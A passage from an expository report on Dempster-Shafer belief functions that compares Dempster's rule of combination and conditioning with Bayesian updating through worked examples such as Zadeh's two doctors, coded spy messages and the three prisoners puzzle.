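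The earlier figures for Betty show how badly the assumption can fail. Suppose that trees fall on 1% of occasions and that each woman is reliable 90% of the time, independently of the other and of the tree. When unreliable, each tosses a coin to decide what to say. On 10,000 occasions, both will report a fallen tree about 115 times. Both are reliable on 81 of these, exactly one is reliable on 9, and neither is on 25. At least one is therefore reliable on 90, so the posterior probability that their statements prove a tree fell is 90/115, or 0.78. Dempster's rule does not give this well-defined probability with either set of masses. Taken alone, each woman's report gave a posterior probability of reliability of about 0.15, and combining two such masses by the rule gives a belief of only 0.28. Combining the original chances of 0.9 gives 0.99.

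Ruspini and colleagues defend their model with the story of a statistician who observes many cases under the same conditions and records how often the evidence proved a proposition, but not how often the proposition was true. Shafer calls this statistician "quirky" and accepts the story as another standard for comparing one's evidence. But he has difficulty with the frequencies the statistician didn't record, which he regards as fictional in a case like Betty's.

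He concedes, though, that if we did have evidence for every probability in the model, Pearl's objection would be "very cogent", and we would have little reason to ask whether A is provable instead of whether it is true. This is awkward for the epistemic reading, because a full joint model makes m(A) indisputably a posterior but also supplies the posterior probability of A, which is usually more useful. Without such a model, someone has to judge Q directly, as Wilson proposes, or judge that the evidence leaves the original chances unchanged.

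### Counting objects labelled with sets

Another way to make m a probability is to count things. Kłopotek (2018), in *Mathematical Theory of Evidence Versus Evidence*, takes up a complaint by the statistician Larry Wasserman that Shafer's theory has no definition of belief in terms of frequencies. Kłopotek first tries treating Γ as a prediction about the members of a population. In his example, five records each have an observable attribute and a hidden value:

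| Record | Observed | Hidden value | Values left open by the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | d₁ | {d₁} |
| 2 | a₂ | d₂ | {d₂, d₃} |
| 3 | a₂ | d₃ | {d₂, d₃} |
| 4 | a₃ | d₃ | {d₃} |
| 5 | a₄ | d₁ | {d₁} |

The masses are 0.4 on {d₁}, 0.2 on {d₃} and 0.4 on {d₂, d₃}. Excluding d₃ by Dempster's rule removes record 4 and reduces the sets for records 2 and 3 to {d₂}. But the hidden value of record 3 is d₃, so its new set no longer contains its hidden value. The belief in d₂ becomes 1/2, although only one of the three records whose hidden value is d₁ or d₂ has d₂.

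Kłopotek also claims, too strongly, that on this frequency reading two statistically independent belief functions can never both be informative. A counterexample is a lamp that lights only when two switches are on, each set by its own coin toss. Seeing that one switch is off proves that the lamp is unlit, while seeing that the switch is on leaves both possibilities open. The switches are independent, and each gives a mass of 1/2 to {unlit}. Independence does rule out disjoint focal sets from the two sources, since both sets must contain the truth in every case.

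His own solution lets an observation be a set. A shopper sorts shampoo into high-quality, moderate, suspicious and dangerous, using rough tests such as television advertising for high quality and an awful smell for danger. A bottle has only one true quality but can pass more than one test. Of 723 bottles, 190 pass only the test for high quality, 70 pass only the test for suspicious quality, and 39 pass both of these and no other. The mass m({high, suspicious}) is therefore 39/723, or about 0.05. The belief in the same set is 299/723, or 0.41, which is the share of bottles that fail the tests for moderate and dangerous. The plausibility of {high} is 242/723, or 0.33, which is the share that pass the test for high quality, whether or not they pass others.

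Kłopotek stresses that these are probabilities, not bounds on other probabilities. He takes Pl(A), not Bel(A), to be the probability of A, in the sense that the tests return "yes" for A. None of them is the share of bottles whose true quality is high, because the tests are sometimes wrong. m(A) is the probability that a bottle picked at random gives the result A. It is not a posterior given the test result for a particular bottle, since after testing the shopper already knows which set came up.

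This reading changes the meaning of Dempster's rule. Suppose the shopper is convinced that good shops sell only high-quality and moderate shampoo. Six bottles from good shops pass only the test for suspicious or dangerous quality, so the shopper strikes them from the register. Another 39 from good shops pass one favourable and one unfavourable test, and the shopper keeps them but deletes the unfavourable result. The shopper edits the records for bottles from hard-to-classify shops in the same way. The remaining 717 bottles have exactly the masses that Dempster's rule gives when it combines the original masses with the shopper's conviction.

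If the conviction is less certain, the shopper draws a label for each bottle at random, regardless of the bottle, using the masses of the second belief function as probabilities. The shopper discards the bottle if the label and the test result do not overlap, and otherwise keeps only their overlap. Kłopotek proves that this procedure agrees with Dempster's rule on average. In *Dempster-Shafer Belief Function* (2017), he concludes that the rule accommodates "prejudices" rather than evidence.

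The proof shows that a prejudiced shopper could follow Dempster's rule, but not that everyone who follows it is prejudiced. In the shopper's case, the six missing bottles were really on the shelf. But when two truthful senders use random codes, they cannot have used a pair that yields contradictory messages, so the receiver learns something by excluding that pair. Kłopotek claims to have the only correct probabilistic interpretation of Dempster-Shafer theory, but Pearl's conditional probability of proof also reproduces the rule when the senders are truthful.

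### Standards of proof in later work

Pearl and Ruspini use logical consequence to define what counts as a proof. Pinto Prieto, de Haan and Özgün (2023), in *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence*, let the definition vary between agents. They combine belief functions with topological models of evidence, in which each piece of evidence is a set of possible states and an agent can form intersections and unions of these sets. Any nonempty set formed this way is an argument for every proposition that contains it. A justification is an argument that meets the agent's standard. A lenient agent accepts every argument, while a strict agent accepts only those consistent with all the others.

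In their example, a car's sensors indicate that an object ahead is moving (with certainty 0.9), that it is a motorbike (0.75) and that it is a pedestrian (0.45). The last two contradict each other. A fully autonomous car might use the lenient standard to avoid missing a pedestrian, while a driver-assist car might use the strict one to avoid needless alarms. If the agent intersects the pieces of evidence, the lenient standard gives the same result as Dempster's rule, and the belief that the object is a pedestrian is 0.17. Under the strict standard it is 0. Both cars believe to degree 0.9 that the object is moving.

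The same sensor readings therefore give different masses under different standards of proof. The lenient calculation discards only contradictory combinations, which account for 34% of the total. The strict one discards 86%, including the case in which the object is moving, the motorbike sensor is right and the pedestrian sensor is wrong. That case is possible, so the strict masses are hard to read as posteriors of anything, even if they provide a sensible rule for sounding an alarm. Pinto Prieto and colleagues advise against giving each combination of evidence its own epistemic meaning.

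Their model also lets an agent draw a weaker conclusion from conflicting evidence instead of discarding it. For example, the two conflicting sensors could together support "a pedestrian or a motorbike". This flexibility requires more computation. Calculating beliefs in the model is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Pinto Prieto's dissertation, *Combining uncertain evidence* (2024), studies such problems further.

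*A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (2025) returns to a single probability space, as in Ruspini's model. Each state comes with a set of states that represents the evidence, and an ordinary probability measure on the states then yields masses on the sets. The model records which state each set came from, which masses alone do not, so one can merge two pieces of evidence state by state. If a listener hears Betty's one statement twice, merging state by state leaves the mass on {fell} at 0.9, whereas Dempster's rule would treat the repetition as a second witness and raise the mass to 0.99.

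*Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (2026) treats conflict differently. It describes GK, a system that searches for proofs from uncertain premises. GK reports the probability of conflict separately instead of removing it by rescaling, and gives a lower bound on a conclusion's unopposed support. With a 0.7 chance of a proof that the killer was a man and a 0.6 chance of a proof that it was a woman, the bound for a man is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, whether or not the two witnesses are independent. Dempster's rule, which assumes independent witnesses and consistent evidence, gave a belief of 0.48.

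## Mass as a likelihood to be combined with a prior

People usually combine a mass function with others by Dempster's rule. If one of the others is a Bayesian prior, the rule uses the masses the way Bayes's rule uses likelihoods.

### Two messages in code

Shafer derives the rule by adding a second sender to the coded-message story. The two senders draw their codes independently. Suppose the first spy sends BANANA, which decodes to {no} with chance 2/3 and to Θ = {yes, no} with chance 1/3. A second spy has her own code book. Her word decodes to {yes} in a code with chance 1/2 and to Θ in another code with chance 1/2. Because the draws are independent, the chances of the pairs are products:

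| First message | Second message | Chance of the pair of codes | What both imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| {no} | {yes} | 1/3 | contradiction |
| {no} | Θ | 1/3 | {no} |
| Θ | {yes} | 1/6 | {yes} |
| Θ | Θ | 1/6 | Θ |

Both messages are true, so the spies cannot have used the pair of codes in the first row. The receiver removes that pair and divides the other chances by their total of 2/3. The combined masses are 1/2 on {no}, 1/4 on {yes} and 1/4 on Θ. In general,

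m(C) = K Σ m₁(A) m₂(B), over all A and B whose intersection is C,

where 1/K is the sum of m₁(A) m₂(B) over all A and B that overlap. Neither the order nor the grouping of the evidence affects the result. A lecture from NC State (2022) counts this among the theory's attractions, since a user can encode each item separately, judge whether the items are independent, and then combine them.

Rescaling is a form of conditioning, and it changes the chances of the codes. After the first word, the receiver still gave code ω₂ a chance of 2/3. After the second, only the pair in the second row includes ω₂, so its chance is 1/2. The receiver learns about the codes from the words only by ruling out combinations that could not have occurred. This is the partial conditioning that Laskey described for a single message.

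### What a Bayesian must assume

To a Bayesian, Dempster's rule assumes that each sender's possible messages have equal prior probabilities and that learning one sender's message gives no information about the other's. Laskey calls these "implicit but untenable assumptions."

The second assumption can't be literally true of honest senders, because if one spy's message is {no}, the other's cannot be {yes}. A weaker version is enough. If each code decodes its text to a single message, the posterior probability of a pair of messages A and B is proportional to

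π(A, B) m₁(A) m₂(B),

where π(A, B) is the prior probability of the pair. These posteriors match the products in Dempster's rule if every compatible pair of focal sets has the same prior probability and every contradictory pair has probability zero.

Even this assumption is strange for two people watching the same camp. Suppose, for example, that an attack has probability 1/2 and that each spy learns the truth with probability 2/3, whether or not there will be an attack, and otherwise learns nothing. One spy's success is independent of the other's. Each of the messages {yes}, {no} and Θ then has a prior probability of 1/3, so Laskey's first assumption holds. Both spies use the first spy's code book, with independent draws, and both send BANANA.

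| Messages | Prior probability | Share under Dempster's rule | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both {no} | 2/9 | 4/9 | 8/13 |
| One {no}, one Θ | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/13 |
| Both Θ | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/13 |

The middle row covers two pairs, each with a prior probability of 1/9, so the pair in which both messages are {no} is twice as probable as either of them. If the first spy found out that there will be no attack, then there will be none, which makes it more likely that the second spy found out the same. The mass on {no} is 8/9, or 0.89, while the posterior probability that at least one spy learned there would be no attack is 12/13, or 0.92. This gap arises entirely because both messages depend on whether there will be an attack. Rescaling doesn't contribute to it, since the words don't conflict here.

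### Prior times plausibility

Now let one of the two belief functions be a Bayesian prior p, with mass p(θ) on each single hypothesis. The intersection of {θ} with a focal set A is {θ} if A contains θ, and is empty otherwise. Dempster's rule therefore gives {θ} a mass proportional to

p(θ) Σ m(A), over all A that contain θ.

The sets that contain θ are exactly those that overlap {θ}, so the sum is the plausibility of {θ}, and the combined mass is

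p(θ) Pl({θ}) / Σ p(θ′) Pl({θ′}), where the sum runs over all θ′ in Θ.

This is Bayes's rule with Pl({θ}) in place of the likelihood P(E | θ). Pearl concludes that anyone who ultimately wants an ordinary probability distribution can replace a mass function with the plausibilities of the individual hypotheses.

The earlier mass function on {a, b, c} shows how little the result has to do with the individual masses:

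| Hypothesis | m({θ}) | Pl({θ}) | Prior | Prior × plausibility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.3500 | 0.56 |
| b | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.1125 | 0.18 |
| c | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.1625 | 0.26 |

Hypothesis c has more mass than a, but the evidence slightly favours a because the larger sets containing a have more total mass than those containing c. The plausibilities sum to 1.80, which would be an error in a probability distribution but is normal for likelihoods. Multiplying all three plausibilities by the same constant would leave the last column unchanged.

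If a piece of evidence gives mass s to A and the rest to Θ, every hypothesis in A has plausibility 1 and every other hypothesis has plausibility 1 − s. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds on A by 1/(1 − s). For the spy's BANANA, s is 2/3 and the factor is 3.

Pearl thinks people often "use absolute probabilities to communicate instructions about probability updates". Someone who says "I think B is true but I am only 20% sure" expects the listener to become more confident of B. If the 20% were a posterior, a listener who began at 50% would have to become less confident. If it is instead a mass of 0.2 on B, it multiplies the odds of B by 1.25 and raises the listener's probability from 50% to about 56%. Pearl suggests that belief functions could translate such remarks into likelihoods for a computer to process.

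When a mass function is combined with a Bayesian prior, only the ratios between the plausibilities of the individual outcomes affect the result. Those plausibilities can therefore be multiplied as likelihoods, which is easier than applying Dempster's rule. For example, suppose the question is whether there is an attack. Masses of 2/3 on {no} and 1/3 on Θ give "no" a plausibility of 1 and "yes" a plausibility of 1/3. Masses of 3/4 on {no} and 1/4 on {yes} give plausibilities of 3/4 and 1/4. Both pairs are in the ratio 3 : 1, so the two mass functions have the same effect on every prior, although the first gives no belief to an attack and the second gives it 1/4. This difference matters only if no prior is added, and Shafer often wants to stop before adding one.

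### When the plausibilities are the true likelihoods

Having the same form as Bayes's rule does not make the numbers correct. Suppose the chances of the states ω are the same whichever hypothesis is true. Given θ, the evidence E can arise only in a state that leaves θ open, and such a state occurs with chance Pl({θ}). Therefore

P(E | θ) = Pl({θ}) × P(E | θ and a state that leaves θ open).

The plausibilities are proportional to the likelihoods exactly when the last factor is the same for every θ.

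In Dempster's coin example, the last factor is always 1, because the coin and the number ω together determine how it lands. After one head, the coins with chances 0.2, 0.5 and 1 of landing heads have plausibilities equal to those chances, which are also their likelihoods. The head alone puts a mass of 0.5 on the two-headed coin. If only 1% of coins are two-headed and the other two types are equally common, combining that prior with the mass function gives the two-headed coin a probability of 0.03, as Bayes's rule does.

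Betty's testimony is less straightforward, because the correct factor depends on what she says when she is unreliable. Her mass of 0.9 on {fell} multiplies the odds by 10, so a base rate of 1% rises to about 9%. This is correct if an unreliable Betty says "fell" every time. If she says it less often, Dempster's rule understates the force of her report. For example, if she tosses a coin when unreliable, the true factor is 19 and the posterior is 16%. Combining her testimony with the base rate lowers the belief in {fell} from 0.9 to 0.09. That is normal for evidence in favour of an improbable event, but it would be bizarre if 0.9 were already a posterior based on that rate.

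For the spy, let the chance of learning the truth be u, again the same whether or not the enemy will attack. With the first code book, she sends BANANA when there will be no attack if she learns this and uses ω₂, or learns nothing and uses ω₁. The probability is 2u/3 + (1 − u)/3, or (1 + u)/3. If there will be an attack, she sends it only if she learns nothing and uses ω₁, which has probability (1 − u)/3. The likelihood ratio in favour of no attack is therefore

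(1 + u)/(1 − u).

If Laskey's cruder code replaces ω₁, a spy who learns that there will be no attack sends BANANA in either code, and the ratio becomes (1 + 2u)/(1 − u). The masses give a ratio of 3 with either code book. The next table shows the posterior probability of no attack for even prior odds. Dempster's rule gives 0.75 in every row.

| Chance u that the spy learns the truth | First code book: no attack | Second code book: no attack | First code book: message was {no} |
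|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2/3 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

At u = 1/2, Bayes's rule and Dempster's rule both give 3/4 for the first code book, but the message {no} has a posterior probability of 1/2 and a mass of 2/3. At u = 2/3, the mass equals the posterior probability of the message, but the likelihood ratio is 5 instead of 3, so Dempster's rule gives too low a probability of no attack. Even in Shafer's own kind of example, then, the mass can be correct as the posterior of a message or as a source of likelihoods, but here no value of u makes it correct as both.

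The table also shows that the rule leaves out how often the spy learns anything. A spy who hardly ever does has the same effect on the receiver's odds as one who nearly always does.

### Several independent observations

In statistics the likelihoods are usually known, so one can choose a mass function that agrees with them. In *Likelihood-based belief function*, Denœux (2022) requires that combining the mass function with any prior give the Bayesian posterior. By the formula above, the plausibilities of the single hypotheses must then be proportional to the likelihoods. Many mass functions satisfy this, and Denœux picks the least informative. It gives the hypothesis with the highest likelihood a plausibility of 1, scales the other plausibilities in proportion, and puts its mass on nested sets. Shafer had proposed the same construction in his 1976 book without a formal justification, and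 later rejected it.

His reason was a conflict with Dempster's rule. In the three-coin example, suppose two tosses give a head and then a tail. The likelihoods of the head are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and those of the tail are 0.8, 0.5 and 0. One can build a mass function for each toss and combine them by the rule, or multiply the likelihoods first and build one mass function for both tosses.

| Set of coins | Two mass functions combined | One mass function for both tosses |
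|---|---|---|
| {0.2} | 0.19 | 0 |
| {0.5} | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| {0.2, 0.5} | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The belief that the coin is fair is 0.48 by one route and 0.36 by the other. The plausibilities of the 0.2 coin and the fair coin are in the ratio 0.64 : 1 either way, so adding a prior gives the same posterior from both columns. Aickin (2000), in *Connecting dempster–shafer belief functions with likelihood-based inference*, says the conflict arises because two operations fail to commute, since combining beliefs and combining likelihoods give different answers in different orders. Unlike Shafer, Denœux keeps the construction and suggests that independent statistical observations may need a different rule of combination.

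Walley (1987), in *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence*, asks which mass functions would avoid such trouble on a finite set of hypotheses. He uses the commonality Q(A), the sum of the masses on all sets that contain A. For a single hypothesis, commonality equals plausibility, and Dempster's rule multiplies commonalities set by set, apart from rescaling. Walley characterises the functions for which the rule can combine independent observations, and those for which it is consistent with Bayes's rule. The only choices left are a partition of the hypotheses and a scale parameter.

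The coins show why the requirement is hard to meet. The commonalities of the single coins multiply correctly, because they are proportional to likelihoods, but the commonality of the pair {0.2, 0.5} does not. Relative to the fair coin's, it is 0.4 in the middle column and 0.64 in the last. One way to remove the problem is to put all the mass on single hypotheses, in proportion to their likelihoods, because every larger set then has a commonality of zero, which also multiplies correctly. But this gives up masses on larger sets, which were the reason for the theory.

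Walley judges Dempster's rule generally unsuitable both for combining independent observations and for combining prior beliefs with observations. He sees "serious objections" to any theory of statistical inference based on it. His case is strong where a statistical model supplies the likelihoods, because there is then an alternative that agrees with them. It is weaker against Shafer's use of the rule for testimony, where Shafer denies that anyone has the likelihoods.

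### Posteriors entered as masses

The likelihood reading also shows that combining the posteriors from separate items of evidence as if they were masses counts the prior more than once. Each posterior already contains the prior, so multiplying two of them gives p(θ)² P(E₁ | θ) P(E₂ | θ), up to rescaling. A Bayesian who considers the items independent given θ would include only one factor of p(θ). If the prior is uniform, the extra factor is a constant and cancels in the rescaling.

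Hunter (2013), in *Dempster-Shafer vs. Probabilistic Logic*, proves a slightly more general result that allows larger focal sets. Both mass functions must use the same non-overlapping focal sets, which must cover the frame and have equal prior probabilities. The items of evidence must also be independent given each set. The combined masses then equal the posterior probabilities of the sets.

Without equal priors, Dempster's rule and Bayesian updating can disagree sharply. Hunter supposes that two items of evidence each leave a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.9. Dempster's rule combines these to give about 0.99. But if the prior was 0.999, each item was evidence against the hypothesis, and the two together reduce its probability to 0.075.

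Hunter thinks another example reveals a serious defect in Dempster's rule. A fair lottery has 112 participants and one winner. Someone who has compared Jones's ticket with the winning number is 90% certain that Jones has won. Hunter represents this evidence by masses of 0.9 on {Jones} and 0.1 on the set of the other 111 participants, and the fairness of the lottery by a second mass function with 1/112 on each participant. Combining the two by Dempster's rule gives a belief of only 0.075 that Jones has won. Hunter thinks the answer should stay at 0.9, because learning that the lottery is fair is no reason to doubt what one saw on the ticket.

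His 0.9 is a posterior based on equal chances for all 112 participants. For the ticket to raise Jones's probability from 1/112 to 0.9, it must be 999 times as probable if Jones won as if any other given participant did. The masses of 0.9 and 0.1 give a ratio of only 9. If the masses were 0.999 and 0.001, the rule would give exactly 0.9. The example therefore shows how easily a user could enter the wrong number, not that the rule mishandles likelihoods, since most people who say they are 90% certain that Jones has won are stating a posterior.

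Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, prove a condition that rules out this mistake. When all mass is on single hypotheses, Dempster's rule matches Bayes's rule if and only if the prior enters once, as the first piece of evidence, and each later piece enters as likelihoods rescaled to sum to 1. In their example, a Covid test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 20% of those without it. For a positive result, the rescaled likelihoods are 0.82 for infection and 0.18 for no infection. With a prior of 10%, Dempster's rule then gives a probability of infection of 1/3, the same as Bayes's rule.

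Xu and colleagues use the condition to answer critics who say that the two rules agree only when the prior is uniform. In the critics' example, a hypothesis has a prior of 0.2, which three independent events would separately change to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. The correct probability after all three events is 0.73. Combining the three posteriors by Dempster's rule gives 0.14, because the low prior is counted three times. Xu and colleagues first divide each posterior by the prior to recover the likelihoods, and Dempster's rule then also gives 0.73.

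This fully answers the critics where belief functions are additive, but it supports the rule by giving up the reading of mass as a posterior. In the Covid test example, the mass of 0.82 on a single hypothesis equals the probability of infection given the test only for someone whose prior was 1/2.

Xu and colleagues also warn against reading the output as bounds when some mass stays on larger sets. They combine masses of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on {H₁}, {H₂} and {H₁, H₂} with masses of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on the same sets. The result gives H₁ a belief of 0.897 and a plausibility of 0.923. But if all the uncommitted mass in both assignments is first given to H₁, the rule returns 0.973 for H₁, which is above that interval. Dividing the uncommitted mass before combining can give a different result from dividing it afterwards, so the rule isn't equivalent to taking a family of distributions and doing the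 calculation separately for each one.

They present Bayes's rule as a special case of Dempster's. Mahler (2011) argues the reverse in *Dempster's combination is a special case of Bayes' rule*. The two claims are less opposed than they sound, because Bayes's rule on Θ is Dempster's rule with an additive prior, while Dempster's rule in the coded-message example is Bayes's rule for the messages with the peculiar prior that Laskey identified.

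### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic. Two doctors examine a patient. As *Zadeh Example*, a guide to an R package for belief functions, gives the figures, one doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The products are:

- meningitis and concussion, 0.9801, contradictory;
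- meningitis and tumour, 0.0099, contradictory;
- tumour and concussion, 0.0099, contradictory;
- tumour and tumour, 0.0001.

Rescaling raises the last figure from 0.0001 to 1. The doctors agreed that a tumour was very unlikely, and the rule makes it certain.

Bayes's rule gives the same answer. Suppose the doctors began with a uniform prior over the three diseases and made observations that are independent given the disease. Their posteriors are then proportional to their likelihoods, so we can combine them by multiplying and rescaling. Meningitis gets 0.99 × 0, concussion gets 0 × 0.99 and a tumour gets 0.01 × 0.01, which becomes 1 after rescaling. The first doctor has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out meningitis, so if both are right, only a tumour is left.

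The zeros cause the trouble, and small changes to them have a large effect:

| Opinions of the doctors | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in Zadeh's example | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each gives 0.01 to the other's diagnosis and 0.98 to their own | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.005 | 0 |
| As in Zadeh's example, but each is reliable only 90% of the time | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |

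In the last row, each doctor's masses shrink by 10% and the freed mass goes to the whole frame, a step Shafer calls discounting. A belief-function analyst who takes the witness story seriously would do this anyway, since doctors make mistakes.

The R guide obtains a more realistic result by modelling the problem as a small belief network. Its answer agrees with the disjunctive rule, which assigns a mass of 0.98 to {meningitis, concussion}. The rule takes the union of two sets instead of their intersection, so it assumes only that at least one doctor is right.

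Zadeh's example is therefore a poor reason to prefer Bayes's rule to Dempster's, but a better reason to check the assumption that no contradictory pair could have occurred. If the sources are truthful spies, discarding 99.99% of the pairs is startling but correct. If they are doctors, so much conflict is strong evidence that one of them is wrong, a possibility that the original masses excluded.

### Repeated evidence and known chances

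Pei Wang (2013), in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, argues that Dempster's rule conflicts with the claim that ordinary probabilities are a kind of belief function. He considers a long series of independent outcomes, each giving some support to a hypothesis H or to its negation. He proves that four statements from Shafer's 1976 book are inconsistent in this case: the chance of H is the limiting share of favourable outcomes, this chance becomes the degree of belief in H, weights of evidence add up, and Dempster's rule is the right way to combine evidence.

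For instance, suppose each outcome gives mass 0.1 to the side it supports and 0.9 to Θ, and that 60% of outcomes favour H. The belief in H is 0.89 after 100 outcomes and almost exactly 1 after 1,000, so it does not settle at 0.6. In the limit, repeated combination gives a belief of 1 if the favourable evidence outweighs the unfavourable, 0 if the unfavourable outweighs the favourable, and 0.5 if they balance, so the belief would reach 1 whether the chance of an outcome favouring H were 0.51 or 0.99.

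Wang also finds it counterintuitive that combining an additive belief function with an identical one usually changes it. If two sources each give H a mass of 0.6 and its negation 0.4, the combined mass on H is 0.69. That result is wrong if both sources are reporting the same known chance of 0.6.

Likelihoods behave this way, and they should, because a long run of mostly favourable outcomes ought to make a fixed hypothesis, such as "this coin favours heads", nearly certain. Each favourable outcome in the example multiplies the odds on H by 1/0.9. Two independent findings that each favour H by 3 : 2 together favour it by 9 : 4, or 0.69 after normalising. Wang's proof counts against the second of his four statements, that the chance of H is also the limiting degree of belief in it. He considers giving that statement up, but thinks belief functions would then have only a loose connection with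 probability.

Making the possible chances themselves the hypotheses, as in the three-coin example, keeps a closer connection. The evidence then concentrates belief on the coin whose chance best fits the observed frequency, and 0.51 and 0.99 remain distinct. Wang finds this unattractive because the user needs a finite list of possible chances from the start, and because probability becomes what the belief function is about instead of a special case of a belief function. But a Bayesian estimating an unknown chance also has beliefs about it, so the second complaint applies to ordinary Bayesian statistics as much as to Shafer's theory.

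## Conditioning and the three prisoners puzzle

When a Bayesian learns that the truth lies in a set B, the probability of A changes from P(A) to P(A and B) / P(B). Dempster's conditioning, the corresponding operation for belief functions, is Dempster's rule with a second mass function that puts all its mass on B. Each focal set shrinks to its overlap with B, sets that do not overlap B drop out, and the user rescales the remaining masses to sum to 1. This gives

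Pl(A | B) = Pl(A and B) / Pl(B)

Bel(A | B) = [Bel(A or not-B) − Bel(not-B)] / [1 − Bel(not-B)].

If the belief function is additive, plausibility equals probability, so the formula for Pl is Bayes's rule. For example, if a, b and c have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, ruling out c changes the probabilities of a and b to 0.29 and 0.71 in both theories.

The two can differ when larger sets have mass. In the mass function on {a, b, c} from the start of the report, ruling out c removes the 0.15 on {c}. The 0.30 on {a, c} moves to {a}, the 0.10 on {b, c} moves to {b}, and the 0.10 on Θ moves to {a, b}. After rescaling, the belief in a rises from 0.10 to 0.47 and its plausibility from 0.70 to 0.82.

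Most of the rise in belief comes from {a, c}, because its whole mass of 0.30 goes to a. A Bayesian who had divided that mass between a and c would keep only a's share. If we condition every distribution that the original masses allow, the probability of a ranges from 0.18 to 0.93. Pearl stresses that Dempster's conditioning never gives a wider interval than this and can give an absurdly narrow one.

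### The guard's answer

Pearl's main example is the three prisoners puzzle, which the statistician Persi Diaconis had raised in a 1978 review of Shafer's book. In Shafer's version, one of Art, Bob and Carl will be executed, each with probability 1/3, and the other two will go free. The guard knows who will die but may not tell Art his fate. Art persuades him to name one man, either Bob or Carl, who will go free, and the guard names Carl.

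If Bob is to die, the guard has to say "Carl", and if Carl is to die, he has to say "Bob". He has a choice only if Art is to die. Let q be the chance that he then says "Carl". The probability that Art is to die and the guard says "Carl" is q/3, and the probability that Bob is to die and the guard says "Carl" is 1/3. Therefore

P(Art dies | guard says "Carl") = (q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q/(1 + q).

If the guard chooses fairly, q = 1/2 and Art's risk stays at 1/3. If Art knows nothing about how the guard chooses, his risk could be anything from 0 to 1/2.

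For a belief function, the frame has to include both who will die and what the guard says. Art's third of the mass goes to a set of two possibilities, because nothing determines which name the guard would give:

| Who will die | What the guard could say | Mass | Mass after "Carl" | Mass after "Bob" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | "Bob" or "Carl" | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bob | "Carl" | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
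| Carl | "Bob" | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |

After either answer, the belief and the plausibility that Art will die are both 1/2. Pearl says this gives the false impression that precise information is available.

The calculation is an example of what Laskey calls partial conditioning. It rules out Carl and keeps equal chances for Art and Bob, although the guard was certain to say "Carl" if Bob was to die and had only a chance q of saying it if Art was. The next table shows the Bayesian answers for several guards:

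| Chance q of saying "Carl" when free to choose | Art's risk after "Carl" | Art's risk after "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No value of q produces the last row. Gong and Meng (2017) explain why in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, using a version of the story in which execution and release are swapped. The answer is 1/2 after "Carl" only if the guard always says "Carl" when he can, and 1/2 after "Bob" only if he always says "Bob" when he can. Using Dempster's rule amounts to assuming, after either reply, the kind of guard most likely to have given it.

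### Mary's sandwich

Pearl draws a more general objection from the puzzle. He argues that a person's belief in A, before assuming anything about B, should lie between their belief in A assuming B and their belief in A assuming not-B. Probabilities obey this "sandwich principle" because P(A) is a weighted average of P(A | B) and P(A | not-B). The belief that Art will die violates it, because it starts at 1/3 and becomes 1/2 after either answer.

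Pearl also gives an example without rescaling, since rescaling might be blamed for the problem. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter has no idea, so he tosses a fair coin and guesses ham on heads and turkey on tails. Paul reasons that, whichever sandwich Mary made, he has a 50% chance of winning.

In the belief-function analysis, heads and tails each have mass 1/2. Neither result alone implies that Paul wins, because that also depends on whether the sandwich is ham or turkey, so the belief that he will win is 0. If Mary then says that the sandwich is ham, heads implies a win, and if she says it is turkey, tails does. Either way, the belief rises to 1/2.

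Pearl explains the jump by reading belief as the probability of a proof. Before Mary speaks, the belief is the chance that the coin alone proves that Paul wins. Afterwards, it is the chance that the coin and Mary's answer together prove it. These are different propositions, so the earlier probability need not lie between the later ones. A posterior probability that Paul wins concerns the same proposition throughout. The example therefore shows that belief in A cannot in general be the probability of A, but it is consistent with Pearl's reading.

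Pearl also thinks the jump makes belief a bad guide to action. If Paul valued Mary's promise at his belief times $1,000, it would be worth nothing before she spoke and $500 afterwards. He would pay up to $500 to learn what was in the sandwich, although his chance of winning would be the same. Pearl adds that imagining the possible answers would be enough, without hearing the real one. Similarly, a prisoner like Art might wait calmly for the verdict until he asked the guard a question, then try to escape, whichever name he heard.

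This charge assumes that people act on belief alone. The plausibility of winning falls from 1 to 1/2 when Mary answers, so someone who acted on plausibility would pay *not* to be told. Using both numbers might help Paul but not Art, whose belief and plausibility both rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

### What the guard could have said

Shafer replies that the three prisoners began as a puzzle about ordinary probability. If Art conditions only on the proposition that Carl will go free, Bayes's rule also gives 1/2. Art's mistake is to ignore how he learned this. He should condition on the guard's saying it, and for that he needs a probability for what the guard would say in each case. Shafer thinks Art cannot make a good Bayesian argument if he has no evidence about q.

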